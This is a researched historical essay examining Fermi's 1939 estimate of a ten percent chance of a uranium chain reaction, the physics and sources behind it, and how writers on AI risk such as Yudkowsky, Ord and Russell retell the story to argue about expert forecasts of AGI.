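# Fermi's 1939 "remote possibility": a physicist's ten percent estimate and what it shows about expert forecasts of AI

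## What did Fermi say in 1939, and how do we know?

Around the end of January 1939 Enrico Fermi, an Italian physicist who had just won the Nobel Prize and moved to Columbia University, told two colleagues that a nuclear chain reaction in uranium was a "remote possibility". One of them, Isidor Rabi, asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi answered that ten percent is not remote if it means one may die of it. On 2 December 1942 Fermi ran the first nuclear reactor. Writers on artificial intelligence repeat the story as a warning about experts who call artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI able to do the full range of human intellectual work) impossible or far off.

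The other colleague in the room was the Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, and nearly everything we know about the conversation comes from him. The meaning of Fermi's ten percent is less obvious than it looks, and explaining why takes a little physics.

### Fission and the chain reaction

Fission splits a heavy nucleus, such as uranium's, into two lighter ones. Gram for gram, it releases several million times as much energy as a chemical reaction, according to the historian Richard Rhodes in *Core Stories* (2017). A neutron, one of the particles that make up nuclei, can trigger fission by striking a uranium nucleus.

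Fission can be a source of power or explosions only if the splitting nucleus releases neutrons, because otherwise an experimenter has to supply one for every nucleus that splits. These secondary neutrons may split other nuclei, and if each fission causes on average at least one more, the process keeps itself going as a chain reaction.

Physicists describe a chain reaction with the multiplication factor, k, which is the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. The reaction sustains itself when k is at least 1. Suppose 100 nuclei split and release 250 neutrons. If 150 of those escape from the uranium or are absorbed by nuclei that don't split, the other 100 cause new fissions and k is exactly 1. If 160 are lost instead, only 90 fissions follow, k is 0.9, and the reaction dies out. A chain reaction is therefore possible only if fission releases enough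 neutrons to make up for the losses.

The losses are heavy in natural uranium because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, which slow neutrons split readily. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which mostly absorbs neutrons. Physicists didn't confirm this by experiment until March 1940, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*; Fermi had guessed that uranium-238 was the isotope that split. In January 1939 nobody had yet observed a secondary neutron.

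### From "moonshine" to "Nuts!"

Szilard had been thinking about chain reactions for more than five years by then. By his own account in *Reminiscences* (Szilard, 1968), he read in a London newspaper in September 1933 that Lord Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of the day, had dismissed talk of industrial-scale atomic energy as moonshine. He was still pondering this when he stopped for a red light at Southampton Row. As he crossed the street, it occurred to him that an element that emitted two neutrons for each one it absorbed could sustain a chain reaction if the mass were large enough.

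He knew of no such element. In the spring of 1934 he applied for a patent on the principle anyway, and later signed it over to the British Admiralty, because that was the only way to keep a patent secret. He had read H. G. Wells's novel about atomic bombs and did not want the idea to become public. Other physicists showed no enthusiasm. His first candidate, beryllium, turned out to be stable, and some years later indium proved unsuitable too. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent, since he could not make the process work.

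In *The Legacy of Fermi and Szilard* (1974), Herbert Anderson dates the discovery of fission, by Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann in Berlin, to the next day. Anderson was a graduate student at Columbia at the time and became Fermi's regular co-worker. Szilard heard the news in Princeton in early January and realized at once that the fragments should emit neutrons. On 26 January he cabled the Admiralty to keep the patent after all.

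That day, Fermi also raised this possibility at a conference in Washington. The fragments of a split uranium nucleus would have too many neutrons for their size, so some might escape during the splitting. This was only a guess, Anderson wrote, but everyone in the room could see what it implied, and physicists left to telephone their laboratories.

Szilard was not there. He had caught a cold in the rain in Princeton and spent a week or more in bed with a fever. When he recovered, he went to see Rabi, who told him that Fermi had similar ideas and had already talked about them. This alarmed Szilard, who expected a war and did not want German physicists to get there first. Fermi was out, so Szilard asked Rabi to tell him that these things ought to be kept secret, because fission very likely gave off neutrons, which might lead to a chain reaction and then to bombs.

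A few days later Szilard asked Rabi what Fermi had said, and Rabi told him, "Nuts!" Rabi didn't know why Fermi had said it, so the two went to Fermi's office to ask. By Szilard's account, Fermi explained that there was "the remote possibility that neutrons may be emitted" when uranium splits, "and then of course that a chain reaction can be made." Rabi asked what he meant by "remote possibility", and Fermi said ten percent. Rabi replied that ten percent is "not a remote possibility if it means that we may die ...". He said that if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying, he would get excited about it.

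Szilard recalled writing to the French physicist Frédéric Joliot about the matter just after the conversation, and that letter is dated 2 February. If he had the order right, the conversation took place within a week of the Washington meeting.

### What was the ten percent about?

On a literal reading of his sentence, Fermi doubted that fission emits neutrons, but thought that if it did, a chain reaction would follow "of course". The grammar also allows "remote possibility" to cover both steps together. On neither reading did Fermi give a ten percent chance of an atomic bomb, though Rabi seems to take it that way in his reply about dying. Fermi also gave no date. He was talking about a fact of nature that an experiment could settle, and he was already planning the experiment. Anderson's notebook has a list, dated 29 January, of the measurements Fermi wanted done right away on his return from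 Washington.

That "of course" is odd, because Anderson recalled that Fermi understood from the first that a chain reaction needed more than one neutron per fission on average, and that not too many could be lost on the way. Either Fermi was talking loosely, or Szilard condensed a longer answer into one sentence. The historian Spencer Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), says instead that Fermi doubted whether a splitting nucleus would release *enough* neutrons. This makes more sense as physics, but it is not what Szilard remembered him saying.

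Fermi's "Nuts!" was probably a response to the request for secrecy, not a verdict on the chain reaction. He can hardly have thought a chain reaction was a crazy idea, because he had put it to a roomful of physicists a few days before. The request for secrecy was the new part of the message Rabi brought him, and Weart presents "Nuts!" simply as Fermi's answer to it. Fermi's later behavior fits this reading. On 4 February, two days after Szilard's letter to Joliot, Fermi also wrote to Joliot and mentioned that he was working on uranium fission, but said nothing about keeping secrets. The following year, he lost his temper when Szilard asked him to hold back a measurement on graphite.

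Szilard, too, placed their quarrels outside the physics. "On matters scientific or technical there was rarely any disagreement", he recalled in a passage that the physicist Nina Byers quotes in *Fermi and Szilard* (2002); from the start they fought over how to act with a war approaching. But when Fermi was asked to explain "Nuts!", he answered with a probability, not a defense of open publication. The two readings are compatible, since someone who thinks the danger remote will also think it nuts to break with the habits of science because of it.

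Szilard himself summed up the difference in much this way. He said that both men aimed to be conservative, but Fermi took this to mean that one should "play down the possibility" of a chain reaction, while Szilard thought one should count on it and take precautions. In *Three questions about the sustained nuclear chain reaction*, Anderson (1973) gives from memory a version of the remark that is more favorable to Fermi. There Szilard says that as long as Fermi sees some chance that the reaction will fail, he does not want to say that it will work: "he'd rather be sure of his facts". Declining to announce a result before the data are in is different from playing down a danger, and may not be a fault at all. In both versions the two men disagree over what to do about a small chance, and Szilard does not complain that Fermi's number was wrong. Whether it was a fair number for January 1939 has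 to be settled from the physics of the time.

### One witness, twenty years later

Szilard's *Reminiscences* are extracts from conversations with visitors, which his wife sometimes recorded on his tape recorder. A date that the editors inserted puts at least part of the recording in 1960, twenty-one years after the event. Fermi had died by then, so he could not have disputed the account. The text came out in 1968, four years after Szilard died.

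The editors, Gertrud Weiss Szilard and Kathleen Winsor, wrote that they had changed only what was necessary to turn speech into written English. An unedited typescript of the tapes, which survives in a file titled *America 1938 through November 1940*, supports this for the conversation in Fermi's office. It has the exchange in the same words, including the "of course" and the mention of pneumonia. Elsewhere the editors went a little further, changing a beryllium block that Szilard said on the tape he had "made in Germany" to one made in Europe.

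So the printed text is a faithful record of what Szilard said in about 1960. Other evidence supports the outline of his story, since Anderson confirms that Fermi spoke about neutrons in Washington, and the letter to Joliot exists. But Szilard misremembered at least one detail. He recalled borrowing $2,000 from a friend, cashing the check, renting radium with the money and then doing his neutron experiment. Notes filed with the typescript date the check to 9 March 1939, but the experiment took place on 3 March. The error is small, but it concerns the same few weeks as the conversation with Fermi.

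Szilard's stories also changed their wording from one telling to the next. In the 1968 text, Rutherford's remark "set me pondering". In the passage that Anderson read out in a December 1972 talk as coming from Szilard's memoirs, Szilard adds that experts who declare something impossible have always irritated him. The published version doesn't include that line. Such changes matter here because the meaning of Fermi's sentence depends heavily on two words, "remote possibility", and even that phrase may be Szilard's as much as Fermi's. In Weart's paraphrase of the letter to Joliot, Szilard uses it himself to describe the chance that he would send a cable later. This proves nothing, but someone recounting what others said can easily substitute his own words.

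No statement by Rabi confirming the exchange has come to light. Weart could draw on oral history interviews with the participants but relies on Szilard for this exchange. Szilard's written outline of the period, in the same file as the typescript, goes from the news of fission to the March experiment without mentioning the conversation, but the outline is so brief that the omission is only weak evidence that it didn't happen.

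Fermi had a good opportunity to tell this story in a talk at Columbia on 30 January 1954, fifteen years almost to the day after the conversation. He spoke without notes about how the work there began, and *Physics Today* printed a transcript the following year as Fermi (1955), *Physics at Columbia University*. He described the Washington meeting and Szilard's campaign for secrecy, which he called, with some amusement, an extremely novel idea for physicists. He did not mention Rabi's errand, the word "Nuts!" or a ten percent estimate.

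Two of Fermi's remarks bear on the number. He recalled that the thinking at Washington was that after so violent an upset of the nucleus it was "not improbable" that some neutrons would come off. This is hard to reconcile with a ten percent chance of the same thing, although by 1954 he had known the answer for fifteen years, and that may have influenced his wording. He also said that once Joliot had published, a chain reaction seemed to most physicists "a vastly more real possibility" than before, which fits a low estimate in January. Fermi counted himself among the pessimists in guessing the relevant quantities, so ten percent is in character, but our evidence for the figure is Szilard's account.

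Most people who know the story know it through Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* (1986), which won a Pulitzer Prize and reached far more readers than the 1968 academic annual that published Szilard's account. The remark about being conservative, as Byers quotes it from Rhodes's book, is Szilard's text with a few words cut, so it doesn't independently confirm what Szilard wrote.

Something like the anecdote probably happened. Szilard had no need to invent Rabi's part, and he gave Rabi the best line. Fermi's conduct and Anderson's account both support the gist, that Fermi thought a chain reaction unlikely and Szilard thought the matter urgent. The exact figure, and the exact words Fermi was answering when he gave it, are much less certain.

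### What followed

The neutrons turned up within about five weeks. On 3 March 1939 Szilard and Walter Zinn, another physicist working at Columbia, put radium inside the block of beryllium, which then gave off slow neutrons, and placed uranium nearby. Any *fast* neutrons they detected would have to come from fission. It took them one afternoon to see some. Fermi and Anderson found the same with an experiment of a different design, after borrowing Szilard's neutron source to rule out an objection that Szilard had raised. The Columbia groups estimated about two neutrons per fission, which, as Weart notes, made a chain reaction look only barely possible. (The true value is about 2.5.)

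Both groups sent papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. A few days later Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian physicist, argued to Fermi that the papers should be kept secret. Fermi thought they should be published, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, and he arranged for the journal to hold them. Then word came that Joliot's team in Paris had already published the discovery of the neutrons. Fermi saw no point in further silence, the head of the department eventually agreed with him, and the papers came out in April. Fermi later wrote in *Fermi's Own Story* that the group had privately agreed to delay publication and had not done so lightly, but he left out that he had been against it.

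A chain reaction did not follow "of course" from the fact that fission gives off neutrons. Someone still had to get k up to 1 in natural uranium, despite the neutrons absorbed by uranium-238, and this took another three and a half years. Fermi and Szilard tried slowing the neutrons with water, found that it absorbed too many, and turned to graphite. In 1942 the work moved to the University of Chicago. The plan was to build the reactor in a forest outside the city, but labor trouble delayed construction, and Fermi persuaded the project's director, Arthur Compton, that it would be safe to build on campus. Compton did not ask the university's president because, as Anderson quotes him, the president could only have refused. Fermi's team stacked the uranium and graphite of Chicago Pile-1 in a squash court under the stands of the football field, and on 2 December 1942 it sustained a chain reaction.

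## How do Yudkowsky, Ord and others tell the story, and what do they conclude from it?

People who tell the Fermi story in debates about AI usually use it to argue against the view that AGI is far away and nobody can do useful work on its dangers yet, so we should wait until it is closer. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky responded to this view at length in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017).

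### Waiting for the alarm

The title refers to a 1968 experiment in which the psychologists Bibb Latané and John Darley had students fill out a questionnaire in a room that began to fill with smoke. Of eight groups of three students, five did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students responded 75 percent of the time when alone, but only 10 percent of the time when sitting with two actors who feigned indifference. Yudkowsky attributes this to everyone checking whether the others look worried while trying to look calm themselves. A fire alarm is weaker evidence of fire than smoke under a door, but once it rings nobody looks foolish for leaving. He thinks that people who want to wait are counting on some event to make it just as acceptable to act on AGI, and that no such event will come.

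Yudkowsky uses Fermi as a historical example. He claims that a key technology very often seems decades away five years before it arrives, sometimes even to the people who go on to build it. He writes that Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years away, two years before they flew. He also writes that Fermi "voiced 90% confidence" in 1939 that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he ran one.

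Yudkowsky explains such misjudgments by arguing that experts who call something fifty years off are mostly reporting a state of mind, "I don't see how to do the thing", which feels the same fifty years before the breakthrough as two years before it. Suppose nine in ten researchers say they can't see how to do it when the breakthrough is fifty years away, and nine in ten also say so when it is two years away. Then hearing them say it should not shift anyone's odds between the two dates. The argument gives no reason to think AGI is near, and Yudkowsky concedes that people were also saying "fifty years" sixty years ago.

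He adds that progress depends on "peak knowledge, not average knowledge". A breakthrough comes when the best-informed people can achieve it, so other researchers' own sense of the difficulty tells them little about how close it is. Three months before the Chicago reactor ran, Fermi no longer thought nuclear energy was impossible or decades away, because he was at the center of the work. Yudkowsky guesses that a physicist outside the project would still have felt it was fifty years away while the pile was running. If Fermi and the Wrights couldn't foresee their own successes three years ahead, he argues, other people are even less likely to foresee them.

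Much of the essay's argument doesn't depend on the Fermi story. Yudkowsky also argues that researchers judge the future by how difficult it is to work with today's tools. He describes asking a conference panel of well-known AI researchers, who agreed that AGI was very far off, to name the least impressive thing they were very confident nobody could do within two years. After a silence, two of them ventured answers. One named a robot that puts away the dishes without breaking any, and the other named a score of 80 or 90 percent on Winograd schemas, which test whether a machine can use common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best result at the time was between 50 and 60 percent, and a paper from within about six weeks of the conference reached 70 percent.

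He also cites a survey of 352 AI researchers by Katja Grace and colleagues, which is more direct evidence about AI forecasts than anything a physicist said in 1939. Some respondents were asked when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and they gave a 50% chance of it within 121 years. Others were asked about every *task* and gave a 50% chance within 44 years. Yudkowsky takes the gap as a sign that the researchers had no real estimate to report.

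### Whether, not when

Yudkowsky's ninety percent follows arithmetically from what Szilard reported. A chain reaction needs secondary neutrons, so if Fermi gave the neutrons a ten percent chance, he gave the chain reaction at most ten percent, which leaves at least ninety percent against it. But the tone is different, because Yudkowsky has Fermi volunteering near-certainty that a chain reaction can't be achieved, whereas Szilard has him putting a number on a remote possibility when asked how remote it is.

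A bigger problem is that Yudkowsky is arguing about technologies that seem decades away, while Fermi gave no date. Someone can give a chain reaction a ten percent chance of being possible and still expect physicists to have one running in a few years if it is. The remark shows that Fermi doubted a chain reaction was possible, but not that he misjudged how soon one could be built.

For that Yudkowsky has only a second remark. He believes Fermi also said, about a year later, that if net power from fission was possible it would be fifty years off, but he admits that he "neglected to keep the citation". One web search for a source turned up nothing. That doesn't prove that Fermi never said it, though nobody should repeat it as fact on this evidence. The number is the same as Wilbur Wright's, which comes just before it in the essay, and the two may have run together in Yudkowsky's memory. (This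 is a guess.)

The remark also fits poorly with what Fermi was doing. In the months after the discovery of the neutrons, he, Szilard and Anderson tested uranium in water and found that it emitted more neutrons than it absorbed. By Szilard's account, they believed that such a system would sustain a chain reaction until the physicist George Placzek told them they were wrong. Fermi then kept looking for an arrangement of water and uranium that might work. So within about five months of saying ten percent, he had for a while thought they were close to achieving a chain reaction. He could still have said in 1940 that useful *power* was fifty years off, since a pile that barely sustains itself is a long way from a power station, but then the reactor of 1942 would not prove him wrong.

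The Wright anecdote suits Yudkowsky's point much better because it includes a date. Toby Ord, a moral philosopher at Oxford, tells both stories in *The Precipice* (2020). His footnote, quoted in Aird's *Failures in technology forecasting?* (2020), gives the source as a speech Wright made to the Aéro-Club de France in 1908. Wright confessed that in 1901 he had told his brother Orville that men would not fly for fifty years. So here too the evidence is one man's memory, though Wright was at least recalling his own words. He was speaking seven years later, and his earlier pessimism made his success more impressive. Aird suggests that the 1901 remark may only have been an expression of frustration.

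### The number moves to a footnote

Ord uses the stories more cautiously, allowing that experts may usually be right. In the passage that Aird quotes, he concludes that when eminent scientists confidently dismiss a technology, we have reason to be skeptical of it "but not to bet our lives against it", because "their track record just isn't good enough for that".

In the main text, Ord writes that Fermi told Szilard the chain reaction was "but a 'remote possibility'", and that four years later Fermi was overseeing the first one. This is closer to Szilard's account than Yudkowsky's version is. It keeps the phrase Szilard remembered, and the interval is about right (it was three years and ten months). Like Yudkowsky, Ord leaves out the neutrons and has Fermi speak directly about the chain reaction. Ord puts the ten percent estimate and Rabi's answer to it in a footnote.

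Ord puts Fermi's ten percent estimate and Rabi's answer outside the main text, which is odd because Rabi's answer supports Ord's conclusion better than the story in the main text does. Ord argues that we shouldn't bet our lives on an expert's doubts, and Rabi told Fermi almost exactly that. Without the number, a reader can take "remote" to mean one in a thousand or one in a million, which makes Fermi's error look far worse.

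The story was soon retold without the footnote. *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), an interview with Ord about the book by the careers organization 80,000 Hours, includes it in a list of surprising facts. In that version, Fermi tells colleagues that a chain reaction is a "remote possibility", and four years later he is running the first reactor. The next sentence is about Wilbur Wright, and the list mentions neither the ten percent estimate nor Rabi. Nothing in it is false, but a reader would think that Fermi had almost ruled out a chain reaction.

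Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, draws a similar lesson. Aird names him as another author who uses the Fermi case, but in the opening chapter of *Human Compatible*, Russell (2019) instead tells the story of Rutherford's "moonshine" and Szilard's walk, and the book's index has no entry for Fermi. Russell writes that the problem of releasing nuclear energy went "from impossible to essentially solved" in under twenty-four hours. That overstates Szilard's progress, since he still had no element to try the idea on. Russell concludes that it is "foolhardy" to bet against human ingenuity, especially when humanity's future depends on the outcome.

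Russell applied the same thought to his own field in *Many Experts Say We Shouldn't Worry About Superintelligent AI. They're Wrong*, an article drawn from the book. He criticized a report from AI100, a long-running study of AI, which described superhuman robots as probably not possible. He also answered those who think such robots are possible but far off, with an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's forecasting record. If astronomers found a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069, he argued, we would not wait until 2068 to start work. When to start depends on how long the preparations take as well as on the date of impact.

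### "Fermi reconsidered"

Yudkowsky told the story again in 2025, with his colleague Nate Soares, on a page called *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future* in the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This version includes the ten percent estimate and Rabi's reply, but in other ways it is the least accurate of the retellings.

Yudkowsky and Soares begin with Szilard at the crossing in September 1933, then move, after "a whole adventure", to Rabi asking Fermi whether chain reactions were "the real deal". Fermi answers "Nuts!" They leave out the five years in between and the discovery of fission. They even write that Fermi wanted Szilard to publish the idea for all to see, including Germany and "its new chancellor, Adolf Hitler". Hitler had been in office for six years by the time of the conversation.

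The compression matters because they go on to ask where Fermi got his ten percent and whether the idea just felt crazy to him. In a footnote they dismiss the physical reasons that others have offered in his defense. Fermi had already raised the possibility of a chain reaction himself in Washington, and Rabi had come to him about secrecy, not the physics. Their questions would be good ones if Fermi had first heard of chain reactions that morning and scoffed.

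Yudkowsky and Soares write that after Rabi's line about dying, "Fermi reconsidered." Szilard doesn't report this. He ends his account of the conversation with Rabi's reply, then says that the difference between his position and Fermi's "throughout this" was marked on that first day. Fermi was already planning the experiments, so he didn't need Rabi to make him take the question seriously. He still opposed secrecy in March, and by Byers's account he took about two years to believe in a bomb.

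The supplement also says Fermi lost the argument over publication, but he won it once Joliot had published. Yudkowsky and Soares may be thinking of the later quarrel over graphite, though they don't mention it.

They are also wrong that Fermi remained "a skeptic almost until the moment" the pile ran. Another page of their own supplement, *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, describes how he ordered his team to pull a control rod out another twelve inches and predicted that this time the radioactivity would climb without leveling off. It then doubled every two minutes for twenty-eight minutes, increasing by a factor of about 16,000. According to Invention & Technology's *The Atom Bomb Part 1*, he was so sure of the result that he had sent everyone to lunch first.

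Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that someone can sometimes see a drastic change coming before everyone else does, and that even a leading expert's first intuitions are a poor guide to such changes. They also give Fermi "great credit" for sitting down to argue with Szilard and for changing his behavior while there was still time. He deserves some of that credit. Soon after an experiment detected the neutrons, he went to Washington at the urging of the physicist Eugene Wigner and explained uranium to a Navy committee "in his cautious way", as Szilard recalled, though nothing came of it. But if Fermi changed his mind, he did so because of the experimental data, and he went along with secrecy because his colleagues outnumbered him.

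### Bad odds and bad bets

The retellings mix two separate lessons, one about forecasting and one about decisions. The first is that experts misjudge what is coming, so we should give their doubts less weight. The second, which is Rabi's, is that a ten percent chance is not small if the loss is large enough.

Rabi's point can be expressed as simple arithmetic. If a loss of size L has probability p, the expected loss is p × L, and a precaution that would avert the loss completely is worth buying at any price below that. A company that faces a one-in-ten chance of losing $50 million should be willing to pay up to $5 million to remove the risk, even though the loss probably wouldn't happen anyway. If the precaution removes only a quarter of the risk, the limit drops to $1.25 million.

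In 1939 the precaution was silence, which risked only some delay and perhaps losing credit for a discovery. The danger was whatever Germany might do with a bomb that nobody else had. Rabi did skip some steps, since a ten percent chance of a chain reaction is not a ten percent chance of dying from one. If we assume, purely for illustration, that a chain reaction had an even chance of leading to a bomb during the coming war, and that Germany had a one-in-five chance of getting there first, the risk is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2, or one percent. Silence would still have been worth a sacrifice up to a hundredth as large as the catastrophe. The better objection to secrecy is that it wouldn't have worked, because it needed Joliot's cooperation and didn't get it. Fermi could have made that case without disputing anyone's probabilities, since a precaution that averts almost none of the risk is worth almost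 nothing, whatever the odds.

The lesson about forecasting holds only if Fermi's estimate was a mistake. If a careful physicist with all the evidence of January 1939 would also have said ten percent, the story gives us no reason to trust experts less. Rabi's lesson holds either way, and would have held even if the experiments in March had found no neutrons. Yudkowsky's 2017 argument uses only the forecasting lesson and leaves Rabi out. Ord's warning about betting our lives is mostly Rabi's lesson, which also applies to Ord's own estimate of the risk from AI. In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he puts the chance of creating something more intelligent than humanity this century at about a half, and the chance of then losing control of our future at one in five, which gives a combined chance of ten percent.

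Yudkowsky and Soares reject the moral that *every* remote possibility is worth worrying about if we may die of it. They say that ten percent isn't remote, and that something remote enough would not be worth thinking about. Expected-value arithmetic doesn't supply that cutoff, because a one-in-a-million chance of losing L still justifies spending a millionth of L, which is a great deal if L is everyone alive. Where to stop is a hard question in decision theory, but we don't need to answer it to see that Rabi was right about ten percent.

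## Was ten percent a reasonable estimate at the time?

Whether ten percent was a fair estimate depends on what physicists knew in January 1939, not on what happened in 1942. A chain reaction in uranium required fission to release neutrons, and enough of those neutrons to split other nuclei. Its probability was therefore the chance that fission released neutrons, multiplied by the chance that, if it did, enough of them would split other nuclei. Someone who put these chances at 50 and 20 percent would arrive at Fermi's figure. Someone who put the first at 80 percent would have to put the second at 12.5 percent to get the same result.

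In Szilard's account, Fermi seems to doubt only whether neutrons would be emitted. Yudkowsky's *Being Half-Rational About Pascal's Wager is Even Worse* (2013) quotes the conversation from Rhodes's history, where Fermi says that if neutrons are emitted, "then of course *perhaps* a chain reaction can be made". With the "perhaps", which is missing from the 1968 text, Fermi also doubts whether the neutrons would make a chain reaction possible.

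### Would fission release neutrons?

Szilard recalled seeing at once that the fragments must emit neutrons, "being heavier than corresponds to their charge". The charge of a nucleus is its number of protons, and heavy nuclei need more neutrons per proton than lighter ones do. A uranium-235 nucleus that has just absorbed a neutron contains 92 protons and 144 neutrons. If it splits into barium, with 56 protons, and krypton, with 36, the fragments together have twelve more neutrons than the heaviest stable forms of those elements, which have 82 and 50.

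Szilard gave a further reason in a draft of 13 March 1939, *Instantaneous emission of fast neutrons in the interaction of slow neutrons*. The fragments probably come out in an excited state, meaning that they have energy to spare, and a nucleus with enough spare energy can throw out a neutron. (He had already seen the neutrons by then, so the draft doesn't count as a forecast.)

The surplus didn't prove that fission would release any neutrons, because a nucleus can also lose them through beta decay, in which a neutron turns into a proton and the nucleus emits an electron. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) describes how physicists had watched this happen for years in uranium bombarded with neutrons. Fermi's group in Rome had found several examples, which most physicists took for signs of new elements heavier than uranium. If beta decay had removed all twelve surplus neutrons,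 fission would have released just as much energy per nucleus but been useless as a source of power. In fact, each fission releases about 2.5 neutrons on average, and beta decay removes most of the rest.

No theory could settle the matter in January, and Niels Bohr and John Wheeler didn't publish their detailed theory of fission until September. Some physicists expected neutrons anyway. At Berkeley, Robert Oppenheimer first claimed to prove that fission was impossible, but within minutes of seeing its pulses on an oscilloscope he suggested that it should also release neutrons. John Dunning of Columbia was more guarded, and wrote in his notebook that secondary neutrons would be highly important "if emitted". Otto Frisch, who had named fission and helped explain it, recalled that he hadn't thought of neutrons at all.

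Whether fission released neutrons was still an open question, but the known physics suggested that it did. If Fermi's ten percent referred to the neutrons alone, it was too low. He had no argument on record that beta decay would remove nearly all of the fragments' excess neutrons, and he later recalled that the physicists in Washington had thought the release of some neutrons "not improbable".

### Would enough of them survive?

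Even after the experiments of March 1939, nobody knew whether the multiplication factor k could reach 1. If each fission releases ν neutrons on average, and a fraction f of them cause another fission, then

k = ν × f

With ν at 2.5, f has to be at least 40 percent.

Chicago Pile-1, built of natural uranium and graphite, barely managed it. On its first run k was about 1.0006. For every 10,000 fissions, about 25,000 neutrons came off, of which 10,006 split another nucleus and 14,994 didn't. The fraction f was therefore 10,006 / 25,000, or 0.40024. Now keep the pile and its losses the same and change only the number of neutrons per fission:

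- At 2.4 neutrons, k is 0.96 and the reaction dies out.
- At 2, roughly the Columbia estimate of March 1939, k is 0.80.
- At 3.5, which Joliot's group in Paris reported in April, k is 1.40 and the pile runs easily.

The measurements of spring 1939 were thus consistent with a chain reaction being anything from hopeless to easy. The figure of 1.0006 makes the margin look thinner than it had to be, because Fermi's team stopped building once the pile was big enough to run. A bigger pile would have lost a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface.

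Most of the difficulty comes from the makeup of uranium. Nearly all the fissions in such a pile happen in uranium-235, which accounts for only seven in a thousand uranium atoms. A uranium-235 nucleus is well over a hundred times as likely to absorb a slow neutron as a uranium-238 nucleus, but it is outnumbered by about 140 to one, so the two isotopes absorb comparable shares of the slow neutrons. Uranium-238 also captures neutrons very readily at certain intermediate speeds, which every neutron passes through as it slows down. Placing the uranium in lumps with graphite between them reduces these captures, because many neutrons then slow down in the graphite, away from the uranium-238, before they meet uranium again.

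Szilard worked on this arrangement in July 1939 and thought it very promising. Fermi wrote back that he had considered carbon too, but he had calculated the case of an even mixture, which would work only if the carbon absorbed extremely few neutrons. Szilard was sure Fermi knew that lumps would do better, and concluded that he had done the easier calculation because he wasn't taking the matter seriously. But neither of them knew how many neutrons graphite absorbs until Fermi measured it in the spring of 1940.

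No other isotope in nature could have replaced uranium-235. Thorium and uranium-238 split only when hit by fast neutrons, and too many neutrons slow down or are lost before causing a fission. Other isotopes that might have worked decay much faster and vanished from the Earth long ago. Uranium-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years, and the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, so little more than one percent of the original stock remains. If the half-life had been half as long, uranium-235 would make up less than 0.01 percent of natural uranium today, and a pile of natural uranium and graphite could not have sustained a chain reaction at any size.

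### The mistake about water

Fermi and Szilard got this second step wrong themselves in the spring of 1939, when they believed for a while that uranium and water would sustain a chain reaction. They had compared only the neutrons the uranium gave off with those it absorbed.

Placzek, then at Cornell, saw that they also had to count the neutrons lost in the water. Using less water would reduce that loss, but the neutrons would slow down less, and the uranium would capture more of them without splitting. Placzek recommended helium instead. Fermi found this so impractical that he called it "Placzek's helium" from then on. Szilard took Placzek more seriously and switched from water to graphite.

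Early in 1940 Szilard read a paper by Joliot's group on a similar experiment and worked out that water fell just short of sustaining a chain reaction. Fermi said "Not much" when Szilard asked what he had thought of the paper.

The episode is good evidence about what a reasonable person could have believed in January. By June, two of the best-informed people in the world had detected the neutrons and made a careful measurement, but they still couldn't tell whether they were above or below 1. Szilard had made up his mind sooner. OSTI's *Leo Szilard* quotes his later recollection that on the night he found the neutrons, he had "very little doubt" that the world was headed for grief. He turned out to be right, but two neutrons per fission didn't yet justify so much confidence.

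However, physicists had options other than graphite and natural uranium. Joliot's group worked with heavy water, which absorbs far fewer neutrons than ordinary water. Physicists could also try to separate out the uranium-235, and with most of the uranium-238 gone, the margin would no longer be thin. Once experiments had shown that fission releases neutrons and Bohr had suggested, in February, that slow neutrons split uranium-235, some kind of chain reaction was probably achievable for anyone prepared to spend enough on it. Fermi could not have known in January that there would be a suitable isotope to separate.

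### Yudkowsky's objection and his concession

In the 2013 essay, Yudkowsky argues that Fermi's number was wrong and that Fermi could have avoided the mistake. Yudkowsky knew of "no physical reason whatsoever" to give a chain reaction only a ten percent chance. He writes that existing knowledge suggested by default that one was possible, and that anyone in the 1930s who learned otherwise would have learned a new fact of physics. He also argues that the lack of an experimental demonstration shouldn't have counted for much, since nobody would expect one yet even if chain reactions were possible. He suspects that Fermi was playing the part of the senior scientist who doubts things, and that Fermi would have said one percent if he had seen Rabi's answer coming.

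Yudkowsky also says that Szilard and Rabi gave higher probabilities than Fermi did. Szilard did take the possibility more seriously, but he doesn't report a number for himself or for Rabi. In his answer, Rabi accepted the ten percent and argued about what followed from it.

The argument about new physics works best for the neutrons, and even there it proves less than Yudkowsky wants. Physicists would have learned something new whether fission released no neutrons or 2.5, and neither result would have contradicted what they already believed. The argument fails for the second step, because no law of nature requires k to exceed 1 in any material that people can dig up. Thorium, for example, fissions and releases neutrons but doesn't sustain a chain reaction on its own. A world whose uranium-235 had all decayed would also require no new physics.

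Commenters on the essay made much the same reply, pointing out that nobody had observed secondary neutrons when Fermi spoke and that uranium-235 was the only natural isotope that could sustain a chain reaction. Yudkowsky answered that engineers had soon reached a bomb by two separate routes, uranium-235 and plutonium, so a bomb didn't look barely possible. But the plutonium was made in reactors that ran on uranium-235, so both routes depended on that isotope. He had also suggested that among so many elements at least one was likely to work. That argument is weak because the elements aren't independent chances. Whether fission releases neutrons is largely a single question about fission, with much the same answer for every heavy nucleus, and very few heavy nuclei are available in quantity.

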